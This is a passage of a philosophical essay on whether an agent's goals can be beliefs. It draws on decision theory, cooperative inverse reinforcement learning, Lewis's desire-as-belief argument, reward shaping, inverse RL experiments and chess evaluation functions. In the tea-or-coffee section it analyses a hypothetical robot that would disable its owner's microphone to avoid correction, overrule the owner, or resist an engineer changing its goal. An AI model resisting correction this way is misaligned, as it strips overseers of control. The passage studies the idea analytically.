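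The fallen grape works as a test because it is evidence specifically about how the grapes taste. It tests for evidence responsiveness, a state's capacity to change in the rational direction when evidence bears on its content. But evidence responsiveness can't be all there is to belief, because Sue's desire seems to have it too. The more evidence she sees that the 49ers will lose, the weaker her desire for them to win becomes. We count it as a desire because of its other effects, such as her cheering when they score. So evidence responsiveness is at most a necessary condition for belief.

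### Beliefs that cannot change

Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, defends a requirement of this kind. People rationally ought to revise a belief when they have strong, undefeated evidence against it. But they can only be rationally obliged to revise a state if they are able to, using the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. So a state that someone can't revise in response to such evidence isn't a belief, though it may be a supposition or a pretense.

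The requirement is that the believer be able to respond to evidence, so Fred's belief about the rain can pass even if he is too stubborn to change his mind. Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 passes trivially, because there is no possible evidence against it for him to respond to.

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, reaches a similar requirement by asking what people need the concept of belief for. They need it partly to know which of someone's attitudes they could change by offering evidence, as opposed to bullying or appealing to emotion. To be useful to everyone, the concept can't depend on whether a particular person has the time or skill to persuade the believer. Flores concludes that belief requires a capacity to respond rationally to evidence, though factors such as distraction, social pressure and a wish to keep the belief can mask it. Similarly, a glass wrapped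 in foam is still fragile even though it won't break if dropped.

Delusions are a difficult case. A man with Capgras syndrome, for example, may insist that an impostor has replaced his brother, whatever his family and doctors tell him. If he can't revise this idea, Helton's requirement implies that he doesn't believe it. On Flores's account he may believe it, provided that he has the capacity to revise it and something is masking that capacity. A patient with a masked capacity and a patient with none could look alike for years, and the difference might emerge only if treatment or a change of surroundings let evidence change the first patient's mind.

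On the opposing view, he believes it even if he has no such capacity. He says it sincerely, he may lock his door against the supposed impostor, and he may infer that his real brother is missing and go to the police. Helton considers states that play all these roles and accepts that they are not beliefs if the person can't revise them. Helton thinks belief's connection to norms of rationality is more central to the concept than its connection to inference.

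For a belief–utility split, the opposing view seems better. To explain why the man locks his door, an observer has to attribute to him a high probability that his brother is an impostor, whatever we call the state behind it. That state isn't a desire, since he would be overjoyed to have his real brother back. Decision theory also allows probabilities that never change. If an agent gives something a probability of exactly 1, it gives every alternative 0, and updating by Bayes's rule leaves them at 0. So a state's failure to respond to evidence is a poor reason to classify it as a goal.

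### Tea or coffee

The reverse problem arises when a state that looks like a goal does respond to evidence. Consider a household robot that must serve its owner tea or coffee. The set-up follows cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. The right drink earns 10 points and the wrong drink earns none. The robot thinks each drink is equally likely to be the right one. It can ask, but it loses 1 point for interrupting the owner.

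If the robot serves either drink without asking, it expects 0.5 · 10 = 5 points. If it asks, it will serve the right drink and earn 10 − 1 = 9 points, so it asks.

A second robot has no belief about what its owner wants, and values serving tea at 5 and serving coffee at 5. Asking lowers the total by 1, which would leave it with 4 instead of 5, so it doesn't ask. The two robots would make the same choices between drinks, and between lotteries over drinks, but only the first would ask.

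A third robot has values that change when someone speaks to it. If it hears "tea, please", it starts to value tea at 10 and coffee at 0, and "coffee, please" has the opposite effect. An observer looking only at the effects of the owner's answer couldn't distinguish it from the first robot. But the third robot doesn't ask either. It decides whether to ask using its present values, which put both drinks at 5, so it has nothing to gain from changing them. The first robot asks because it thinks there is already a right answer and that asking will reveal it.

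The amount that the first robot would pay for an answer depends on how uncertain it is. If it gives tea a probability p, serving the likelier drink earns 10 · max(p, 1 − p) on average, so a fully reliable answer is worth

10 − 10 · max(p, 1 − p).

This is 5 points when p is 0.5 and 1 point when p is 0.9. At 0.95 it is half a point, and the robot stops asking. Unreliable answers are worth less. If the robot starts at even odds and mishears the owner one time in five, it will end up 80% sure which drink is right and expect 8 points, so the answer is worth 3. If asking loses no points, an answer can't lower the robot's expected score, because the robot could always ignore it.

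The first robot also can't expect its opinion to move in a particular direction, because its posteriors, like the loan officer's, must average to its prior. If it expected to think coffee more likely by Friday, it would already have a reason to think so today. The third robot can foresee a change in what it values. If it knows that it will hear "coffee, please" in a radio advertisement every morning, it can predict that it will come to give coffee a value of 10, but this gives it no reason to value coffee more now. The first robot would learn nothing from the advertisement, because it plays regardless of what the owner wants.

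The robots also differ in how they react to correction. Suppose the first robot thinks tea is 60% likely to be right and starts making it. It expects 6 points if the owner can't interrupt, and 10 if the owner can interrupt and will object to the wrong drink, so it would give up as many as 4 points to keep its microphone working. The second robot simply values tea at 6 and coffee at 4. If its owner is about to make it serve coffee, which is worth 2 points less to it, it would give up as many as 2 points to switch the microphone off.

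The first robot's openness to correction depends on its being uncertain and on its trust in the owner. Suppose it is 95% sure about tea and thinks that the owner misspeaks 10% of the time. After hearing "coffee", its probability for tea is

(0.95 · 0.1) / (0.95 · 0.1 + 0.05 · 0.9) ≈ 0.68,

so it serves tea anyway. It still has no reason to switch off the microphone, but it will overrule what it hears.

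A robot might ask because it enjoys conversation, not because it is uncertain, but then it would keep asking after it had an answer, or when the owner spoke a language it didn't understand. Asking also doesn't reveal how likely the robot thinks it is that the owner wants tea. We could describe the first robot as giving tea a probability of 0.8 if we multiplied all its points, including the cost of asking, by 0.625 when the owner wants tea and by 2.5 when the owner wants coffee. Serving either drink at once would still be worth 5, and asking would still be worth 9. So asking can show that the robot has a belief about what its owner wants, but the strength of that belief is as hard to identify as the strength of the wife's belief about her husband's recovery.

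### Learning about one's own values

People often talk as though they were uncertain about their own objectives. Someone might say they thought they wanted to be a lawyer, but tried it and found they didn't. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, take this way of talking literally in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* and an earlier essay. They think people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs much as they revise any others.

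Facts about the outside world don't seem to settle what a person should want. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence comes from reward signals in the brain, such as pleasure and disgust. They think people use these signals to infer what they value, whereas in standard reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever behavior led to it.

They distinguish "learning" from "learning about". A system learns if its behavior adapts to its environment. It learns about something only if it represents that thing internally and revises the representation in response to evidence. The third robot learns from its owner's words, while the first learns about what its owner wants.

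Their main example is a plate of escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. They then learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower their estimate of how good it is. Next they hear that the dish is healthy. This gives them no particular pleasure, but they already value health, so their estimate goes up again. Finally, they reflect that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths, and decide that the disgust is weak evidence of what they really value.

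Reinforcement alone wouldn't produce the last step. If the aversion makes people feel disgust at any insect dish, whether or not they value it, disgust is equally likely in both cases, so Bayes's rule gives it no weight. The radio advertisement was useless to the first robot for the same reason. One author adds that people make decisions by averaging over their uncertainty about their values, as they do with any other uncertainty. If so, they should sometimes give something up to reduce that uncertainty, and people do seem to do this when they take an internship or rent in a city before buying a house there.

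A belief has to be about something, but a person's values are not an object anyone can look at. Wentworth and Lorell answer this problem by comparing values to Harry Potter. He doesn't exist outside the books and films, but readers can still make discoveries about him and predict what he will do, because so much of the text fits a single consistent character. They hold that, in the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation would compactly explain many of the person's reward signals. They accept that this is an empirical claim and that the signals might have no such pattern.

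This gives them a way to distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in beliefs about those values. If the pattern in the reward signals changes, as it may with age or pregnancy, the values have changed. But suppose someone thinks they want power, then finds the idea of trampling on others to get it more unpleasant than they expected. If they would have felt the same way at any earlier time, their values have not changed, and they have corrected a mistaken belief about them. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a third kind of case, in which something has interfered with the signal, as when half of a television screen turns blue during a film.

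Several commenters doubted that these beliefs are about any fact. One argued that any odd reward signal could be either an error or an expression of the person's true values, and that no evidence could decide between them. For example, some people are horrified by the idea of living in a machine that simulates wonderful experiences, while others see nothing wrong with it, and each side can give an account of human reward that fits all the data. The authors replied that useful quantities often remain slightly uncertain even after all the data are in. In a simple statistical model of a gas, knowing the velocity of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. They attributed the remaining disagreement about the machine to differences in people's priors. This answer is coherent, but uncertainty about whether to spend one's life in a machine matters far more than a negligible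 uncertainty about temperature.

Another commenter thought that the account of drugs confuses motivation with inference. Some people call a drug rush an intrusion, and others say they love the drug. The commenter attributed this difference to whether people find the thought of themselves pursuing the drug appealing. On this view, those who find it unappealing then describe the urge as coming from outside, but they haven't discovered that their reward signal is faulty.

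A third commenter imagined someone who loses all feelings of pleasure and disgust but has a device that can program them back in. This person would probably use the device to restore their old reactions. But if they can use their values to choose their reward signals, it is hard to see how those signals could be the basis of their values. In reply, Wentworth and Lorell's side compared the case to a company that loses its customer database and rebuilds it from a temporary copy. The database is normally the authoritative record, even though the company has to rely on the copy this time.

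We can test the proposal on particular changes by comparing them with the robots. One comment describes someone who moves to a new community and finds a few years later that they share its politics. Suppose they could have predicted this when they moved, without the prediction bringing them any closer to those politics at the time. Someone learning about values they already had could not consistently expect this, so the change looks more like the third robot's. The person who discovers that they dislike trampling on others is more like the first robot, because they did not expect the discovery but accept it as a correction. Wentworth and Lorell's account may therefore be right about some changes in what people want and wrong about others.

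### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

Some desires may be estimates of how good things are. The philosopher David Lewis used decision theory to argue that the strength of such a desire still cannot be equated with the strength of a belief. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend and a pleasant colleague, while Meane is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good if Meane got the job, so a belief about the good seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best philosopher, and that this desire moved you.

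His opponent thinks that a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Write V(A) for how much someone wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and good(A) for the proposition that A would be good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. The desire for A equals the belief that A is good, so V(A) = P(good(A)), both before and after any new evidence.
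2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much one wants it. Lewis's critics call this premise Invariance.
3. After someone learns A, their belief that A is good is P(good(A) | A). By step 1, this is now also the strength of their desire for A.
4. By step 2, that strength is the same as before, so P(good(A) | A) = P(good(A)). In other words, whether A is true must be independent of whether A is good.
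5. Beliefs often violate this condition, and new evidence can make beliefs that satisfy it stop doing so.

The first robot violates the condition whenever it does its job. Let A be the proposition that it serves tea and good(A) the proposition that the owner wants tea. Before the robot asks, P(good(A)) is 1/2. But it serves tea only if the owner asks for it, so P(good(A) | A) is 1.

Evidence can also destroy independence where it exists. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Meane will get the job and, independently, a 50% chance that this would be good. A colleague then tells you that at least one of the two is true, which leaves three equally likely possibilities. The probability that hiring Meane would be good is now 2/3, but it would fall back to 1/2 if you learned that Meane had got the job.

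Price (1989) took up the thesis in *Defending desire-as-belief*, soon after Lewis's paper appeared. One way to save it is to make the belief conditional, so that V(A) = P(good(A) | A). Learning A then leaves V(A) unchanged, whether or not A and good(A) are independent, because the probability is already conditional on A. In the example of Meane, V(A) is 1/2 before and after the colleague speaks, and still 1/2 after Meane gets the job. Hájek and Pettit (2004) report in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis split the original thesis into this conditional equation and the independence condition, and directed his argument at the second.

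Hájek and Pettit themselves reply that Lewis assumes good(A) is the same proposition whatever the agent's state of mind. On some theories of ethics it isn't. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", its content depends on who is speaking and may shift with the speaker's attitudes. Likewise, if the right action is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own probabilities, then what makes an action right changes with those probabilities. The proposition could shift in just the way needed to keep desire and belief equal. Lewis foresaw this reply and called it "too easy" a victory. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory. But their reply has a serious drawback for an agent that learns about its goals. The first robot learns something from the answer because "the owner wants tea" means the same thing before and after the robot hears it.

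Bradley and List keep the meaning fixed and divide each possibility into a factual part and an evaluative part. If the probability of every combination is the product of the probabilities of its two parts, the parts are independent, and they remain so after the agent learns any purely factual proposition. The original thesis and Invariance are then consistent. But such an agent can never learn anything about what is good from facts. If the first robot's beliefs had this structure, and "the owner wants tea" counted as evaluative, hearing the owner say "tea, please" would not change how likely the robot thought it was that the owner wanted tea.

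Bradley and List also offer a reply that allows facts to be evidence of value. If A and good(A) are correlated, they see no reason to insist on Invariance. Learning that a wise committee chose Meane, for instance, might reasonably make you think better of the appointment. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that Invariance contradicts the decision theory that Lewis was using. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is usually understood as how welcome the news of it would be, and

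V(A or not-A) = P(A) · V(A) + P(not-A) · V(not-A).

The left-hand side is the value of being told something that is true in any case, which Jeffrey sets at zero. As P(A) approaches 1, the second term on the right vanishes, so V(A) must also approach zero. For example, people who are nearly certain to survive the day are not very excited to learn that they will. Bradley and Stefánsson note that this is a feature of how the theory measures desirability, and that the ranking of outcomes need not change.

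They also give a simpler reason to reject the original thesis. Ann and Bob have fallen off a boat. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and almost certain that saving Bob would be good. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save only one. But if your desire to save Ann equals a probability close to 1, your desire to save both would have to equal a probability close to 2, and no probability can exceed 1. How much people want something depends on how good they think it would be as well as on how likely it is to be good.

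Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that rational people want things in proportion to their expected goodness, and argued that this is consistent with decision theory. The robot fits Broome's version exactly. It values serving tea at 5 because it gives a probability of 1/2 to tea being worth 10. A later paper, *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, argues that Broome's thesis can also hold only in trivial cases if one adds three conditions that seem reasonable. Hájek and Pettit point out that Lewis's own argument also defeats weaker theses, on which desire is only nearly equal or proportional to the probability of goodness, because the differences it derives between the two can be large. Even so, his argument doesn't show that a state which guides action can't also be an estimate of how good something is.

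### What a learned goal is a hypothesis about

Suppose someone opens up the first robot and finds a table that lists tea and coffee at 5 each. After the owner answers, it lists tea at 10 and coffee at 0. This could easily look like a change in the robot's goals, and the third robot's table would look the same. To classify the first robot's table correctly, we have to know that its entries depend on a hypothesis about the owner. A game-playing program's learned value function raises the same issue, since its entries are estimates of future reward.

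We can therefore learn something about a state from how it responds to evidence, but only once we have said what the state is supposed to be a hypothesis about. The robot updates its estimate of how good tea is in response to evidence about its owner's taste. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a person updates their estimate of how much they value escamoles in response to evidence about a pattern in their own reward signals. It doesn't follow in either case that everything about the agent's goals is a belief.

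The robot's rule that awards points for giving the owner the right drink is not a hypothesis about anything. If an engineer planned, without the owner's consent, to change this rule so that the robot served whatever the neighbor wants, the robot would have a reason to prevent the change. If the neighbor's taste is independent of the owner's and equally likely to be for tea or coffee, the robot would then give the owner the right drink only half the time, and by its present rule it would lose 5 points per drink on average. Yet the same robot would give up points to let its owner correct it about tea. That it accepts this correction but resists the engineer's shows that its view of the drinks is a belief about the owner, and that pleasing the owner is its final goal.

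## A learner whose reward contains knowledge of its environment

Some reward functions, unlike the robot's rule for awarding points, contain facts about the environment that designers build in to speed up learning. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a learner has little to guide it on the way, so the designer adds smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping.

Careless shaping can change what the learner learns to do. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle toward a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

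### Adding a map to the reward

The paper that Klassen presents, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), describes a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for a step from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward once for each step it has to wait. The theorem is that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks.

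To see why, suppose a learner starts in s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, and collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its discounted total is G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the new total is G − Φ(s₀). (After T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, which shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the learner does, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of its policies. As Klassen notes, this preserves the ranking of all policies and not just the best one, so policies that were nearly the best remain so.

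Ng and his coauthors also proved that any other addition might make the learner prefer a worse policy, unless we know more about the environment. Other additions can be harmless in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterizes all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. The guarantee for potentials is stronger because it doesn't depend on where actions lead.

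A corridor has three squares, A, B and C, with a goal beyond C. The learner can step left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for any other step, and γ is 0.9. If it always steps right, its discounted total is 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. Suppose the designer knows this and uses these three values as the potentials, with 0 for the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
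|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 · 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 · 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| C to goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 · 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| C back to B | 0 | 0.9 · 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

With the original reward, a learner that looks only one step ahead scores 0 for every step from A or B, so it wanders at random until it happens to reach C. With the shaped reward it walks straight to the goal, because stepping right always scores 0 and anything else scores less. The shaping helps because, when the sum in the proof stops after one step, nothing cancels the term γΦ(s₁), which depends on how good the next square is. A learner that adds up the whole sum gets no such help, but it can already find the goal using the original reward.

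The shaped reward now contains the map of the corridor. Klassen points out that if the potentials equal the true values, every state has a value of zero under the shaped reward, so the learner has nothing left to learn about the future. From the learner's steps alone, an observer couldn't tell whether it wanted to reach the goal and had a map, or had a shaped reward and no map. Rescaling creates the same ambiguity, but shaping does so by adding to rewards and subtracting from values.

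### The same map in the starting estimates

Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that a designer can leave the reward unchanged and get the same effect as shaping by adding each state's potential to its starting Q-values.

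Two learners train in the corridor. The shaped learner gets the shaped reward and starts with every Q-value at 0. The head-start learner gets the original reward but starts with Q-values of 0.81 for both actions at A, 0.9 for both at B and 1 for both at C. After each step, each learner moves the Q-value of the action it took a fraction of the way toward the reward it got plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state.

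Suppose both learners step left from B to A. The shaped learner expected 0 and got a reward of −0.171, and its best Q-value at A is 0, so its error is −0.171. The head-start learner expected 0.9 and got no reward, but its best Q-value at A is 0.81, so its error is 0.9 · 0.81 − 0.9, which is also −0.171. If each corrects half of its error, the shaped learner now has Q-values at B of −0.0855 for stepping left and 0 for stepping right. The head-start learner has 0.8145 and 0.9. Both prefer stepping right by 0.0855.

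Wiewiora's proof extends this to every later step by induction. If the two learners' Q-values have changed by the same amounts so far, their next errors are equal, so their next changes are too. The learners' Q-values for a state therefore always differ by that state's potential, which is the same for every action.

The result has several conditions:

- The learners must have had the same experiences.
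- They must choose actions using only the differences between Q-values in a state. Wiewiora notes that nearly all the usual rules do this, including always taking the best action, occasionally taking a random one, and choosing better actions with higher probability. A learner that gave up whenever its best Q-value fell below 0.5 would not qualify, since the shaped learner would quit at once.
- They must use Q-learning, as here, or a related method that learns from the difference between successive estimates.
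- The designer must be able to set a starting value for every state. This is easy with a table, but with continuous states shaping may still have an advantage.

Under these conditions, the two learners choose each action with the same probabilities throughout learning. One has knowledge of the corridor in its objective and the other has it in its starting estimates, but no one could tell which is which from any record of their behavior. The proof doesn't require the corridor to stay the same, so their probabilities would still match if someone rebuilt it during learning.

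### Using an old reward in a new environment

Suppose a wall now separates B from C, and a door has opened from A straight to the goal. A one-step learner that keeps the old shaped reward will stay at B and bump into the wall forever, because doing so scores 0.9 · 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, while stepping back to A scores −0.171.

A far-sighted learner with the same reward and a correct map of the new layout does better. It works out that the door scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so going back and leaving through the door totals −0.171 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0, whereas bumping into the wall forever totals −0.9. The old potentials are out of date, but they don't mislead a learner that adds up all the rewards, because they still cancel in the total.

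The shaping terms stop canceling if the designer assigns the shaped reward to each action instead of to the square the learner reaches. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three states, S, A and B, and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning to S earns 1 from A and −1 from B. A shaped version gives 1 for action a, −1 for action b, and nothing for returning. Under both rewards, the learner does best by always choosing a. If the effects of the two actions are swapped, a learner with the shaped reward still chooses a, which now leads to B and would earn −1 per round under the original reward.

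This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. Fu and colleagues' method trains a discriminator network to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, and trains the learner to make its steps harder to distinguish. When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator has learned how much each action gains or loses compared with the value of the state. This is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the formula used for the shaped column in the corridor table. Used as a reward, it reproduces the expert's behavior in the old environment, but it includes the effects that actions had there.

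To separate the goal from knowledge of the environment, the researchers split the discriminator's output into a reward term that depends only on the current state and a shaping term made of potentials. They proved that if the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected, and the true reward also depends only on the state, then the reward term recovers the true reward up to a constant and the potentials recover the value function.

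They tested this in two simulated tasks. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a target, and it has to go left around a wall during training and right during the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forward, and they shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. The experts had trained on the true reward, which was not given to the method. They then trained a new policy on the recovered reward in the altered environment and averaged its score over five runs.

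| What the new policy came from | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Recovered reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Copying the expert's old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The ant trained on it learned a new gait, turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs, but scored about 41% as much as an ant trained on the true reward. Rewards that could also depend on the action did about as badly as copying the expert, and in the maze they led the point back to the route that was now blocked.

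Later results are less clear-cut. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The state-only reward scored −8.07 in the maze and 175.5 with the ant, and the state-and-action reward scored −19.3 and 46.1. The state-only reward again did better, but the state-and-action reward was clearly of some use. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a failure to relearn on the disabled ant and suggests that the resized legs may have helped in the original experiment. The maze is therefore better evidence than the ant that removing the old dynamics made the difference.

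Qureshi and colleagues also object to making rewards depend only on states. This restriction removes knowledge of the environment from the reward, but it can also remove part of the goal. For example, rewards for walking robots usually include a penalty for large, forceful movements, which a state-only reward can't express. Qureshi and colleagues' method lets rewards depend on actions, and its rewards transferred better than Fu and colleagues' did.

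Another approach is to watch the same expert in more than one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) notes that one environment leaves the reward ambiguous, partly because of shaping, but two can be enough if their dynamics differ sufficiently. In the three-state example, a learner with the original reward would switch to action b after the swap, but one with the shaped reward wouldn't. The paper's method first tries each environment in turn, then picks whichever would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with.

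The approach assumes that the expert acts almost optimally in every environment, with a known amount of randomness, so the expert must know how each environment works. Without this assumption, the observer couldn't tell a learner that wants to press *a* from one that wants the original reward but hasn't noticed the swap. As with the loan officer, we can identify what an agent wants by observing it under two conditions only if we assume something about what it expects.

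### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Potentials never change which policy is best, so they are of limited use to a learner that could never find or carry out that policy. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) asked what reward a designer should give such a learner. They held the designer's objective fixed, tried many reward functions, and kept the one with which the learner did best on that objective over its lifetime.

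In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

A bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average, while one that moved at random ate 60.5. The first bird plans with a model learned from experience, but the model bases its predictions only on what the bird can see at the moment. It keeps predicting worms where the bird has found them before, so the bird gets stuck. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions that the bird hadn't taken recently in the same place. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically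 and ate 408.7 worms.

The designer doesn't care about novelty, which is useful here only because the worms move and the bird can't remember where it has looked. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) supports this reading. In the same kind of grid, a bird that tracked which corridors it had checked ate about 11.5 worms per 100 steps, compared with 7.5 for a forgetful bird with the best reward. The novelty reward made up for much of what the forgetful bird lost by having no belief about where the worm could be.

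They also let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan acted at random whatever its reward, and one that planned eight or more steps ahead did best with the designer's objective as its reward. For birds in between, a reward that differed from the designer's objective helped, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

Another of Singh and colleagues' experiments shows what kind of knowledge ends up in such rewards. A learner lived in a grid with two boxes, which could be in any two of its four corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first half of its life. The best reward function favored opening boxes as well as eating, so the learner practiced with the boxes before they held any food. Food came from opening boxes in all six layouts, and that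 knowledge ended up in the reward. The boxes' locations differed between layouts, so each learner had to discover them and store them in its value function.

According to the paper, shaping would have worked less well here. Shaping is equivalent to setting the learner's starting estimates, so its effect fades with experience, and the learner might lose interest in the boxes before any food appeared. By contrast, a reward that evolution builds into an animal can last a lifetime.

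### What goes stale when only the environment changes

These cases suggest a criterion for finding the knowledge in a reward function. If the environment changes but what counts as success does not, the part of the reward that no longer serves its purpose was knowledge. After the corridor changes, the reward of 1 for reaching the goal is still right, but the potential of 0.81 for A should be 1, because A is now next to the goal. If the designer corrects that one number, the one-step learner at B goes back to A and leaves through the door.

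The criterion also works for the bird. If new worms always appeared where the bird had just eaten, rewarding it for going elsewhere would be a mistake, while rewarding it for eating would still make sense. The novelty reward would also become unnecessary if the bird had a better memory, even if the grid stayed the same. The reward therefore contains knowledge about the bird as well as the worms, so we have to count the learner's own abilities among the things that can change.

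The test can miss some of the knowledge in a reward. In the grid with boxes, rewarding the learner for opening boxes is no less useful when the boxes are moved to other corners. To expose this knowledge, we would have to change the rule that food comes from opening boxes, and someone who had only seen the six layouts might never think to do that. The best rewards tend to contain whatever is true across all the environments the designer considers, so moving a learner among those environments won't reveal it.

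A more basic difficulty is that the criterion needs a standard of success from outside the reward function, which the designer provides in these cases. Fu and colleagues could say that the state-and-action reward had failed because they had the true reward for comparison. But a learner might want the shaped reward for its own sake.

Whether this matters depends on the form of the shaping. If the added reward depends on the states before and after each step, as in the corridor, a learner that tries to maximize shaped reward still ranks its policies exactly as the designer does. A one-step learner that follows the outdated map and bumps into the wall forever is therefore making a mistake by its own standard as well as the designer's, since it gets −0.9 when it could have had 0.

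If the reward depends on the action, as in the three-state example, the learner that keeps pressing a after the swap gets 1 every round, which is what it wants. It hasn't made a mistake, even though the designer would say that its reward is out of date. Similarly, someone might start walking home through a park because it is the quickest way and come to love the walk. When a quicker path opens, they have no reason to take it. The criterion identifies the route's speed as a fact that once explained their preference, but speed is no longer part of what they want. So the criterion can show that part of a reward came from someone's knowledge without showing that the learner now holds that knowledge as a belief.

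A learner that treated the reward for a as an estimate of where a leads would revise it on learning of the swap, so one test for a belief is whether the learner revises it in response to evidence. Wiewiora's learners show that the result of this test can depend on which part of the learner we examine. Suppose both explore the rebuilt corridor for a long time. The head-start learner's Q-value for going through the door at A rises from 0.81 to 1, much as a belief should when evidence corrects it. The shaped learner's Q-value for the door rises from 0 to 0.19, while its reward still contains the old potential of 0.81. The potential alone doesn't respond to evidence, but the sum of the potential and the Q-value rises from 0.81 to 1, exactly as the head-start learner's estimate does.

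## What a chess program's evaluation function knows

The two learners in the corridor stored the same knowledge in different places, and nobody could tell from their steps where each one stored it. Chess programs make a useful comparison because their engineers decided what each part should do. A player wins at chess by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it can't escape. From most positions, a program can't search all the way to the end of the game, so it uses an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. Capturing a rook usually raises that number more than capturing a knight does. This preference could be a goal or a belief about what tends to win games.

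### A piece count written by hand

Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A very simple program might look three moves ahead, add up each side's points in the positions it reaches, and choose the move that leads to the best total its opponent can't prevent. Its code for the rules is its world model. Another line of code gives checkmate a higher score than any number of pieces.

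This program will give up a rook if it sees a checkmate within three moves. If it could look ahead to the end of every game, it would not need the count. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that an agent with a correct model and unlimited planning time could act optimally just by searching. The count makes up for look-ahead that the program can't do, much as the novelty reward made up for the bird's poor memory. The program therefore treats rooks as a means to checkmate.

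Stockfish 8, a leading program of 2016, had a more elaborate version of the same design. It multiplied each of many handcrafted features by a weight and added up the results, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The features included the pieces on the board, how freely they could move and how safe the king was. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

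Stockfish never revised these weights during play. If a new rule let pawns advance two squares on any move, a programmer would have to edit the code for the rules, but the weights for rooks and knights would stay the same until someone retuned them. Evidence changes the weights only through the people who tune them. The weights express the developers' beliefs about chess, though it is less clear that Stockfish had those beliefs itself. But being fixed doesn't make the weights a goal, because beliefs can be fixed too, as with the man who was certain that an impostor had replaced his brother.

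### A value learned from results

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, has no handwritten piece count. Its engineers gave it the rules, which it uses to simulate moves, recognize the end of a game and score the result z as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A neural network takes in a position and produces a value v for that position and a probability for each move. A search then simulates many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly.

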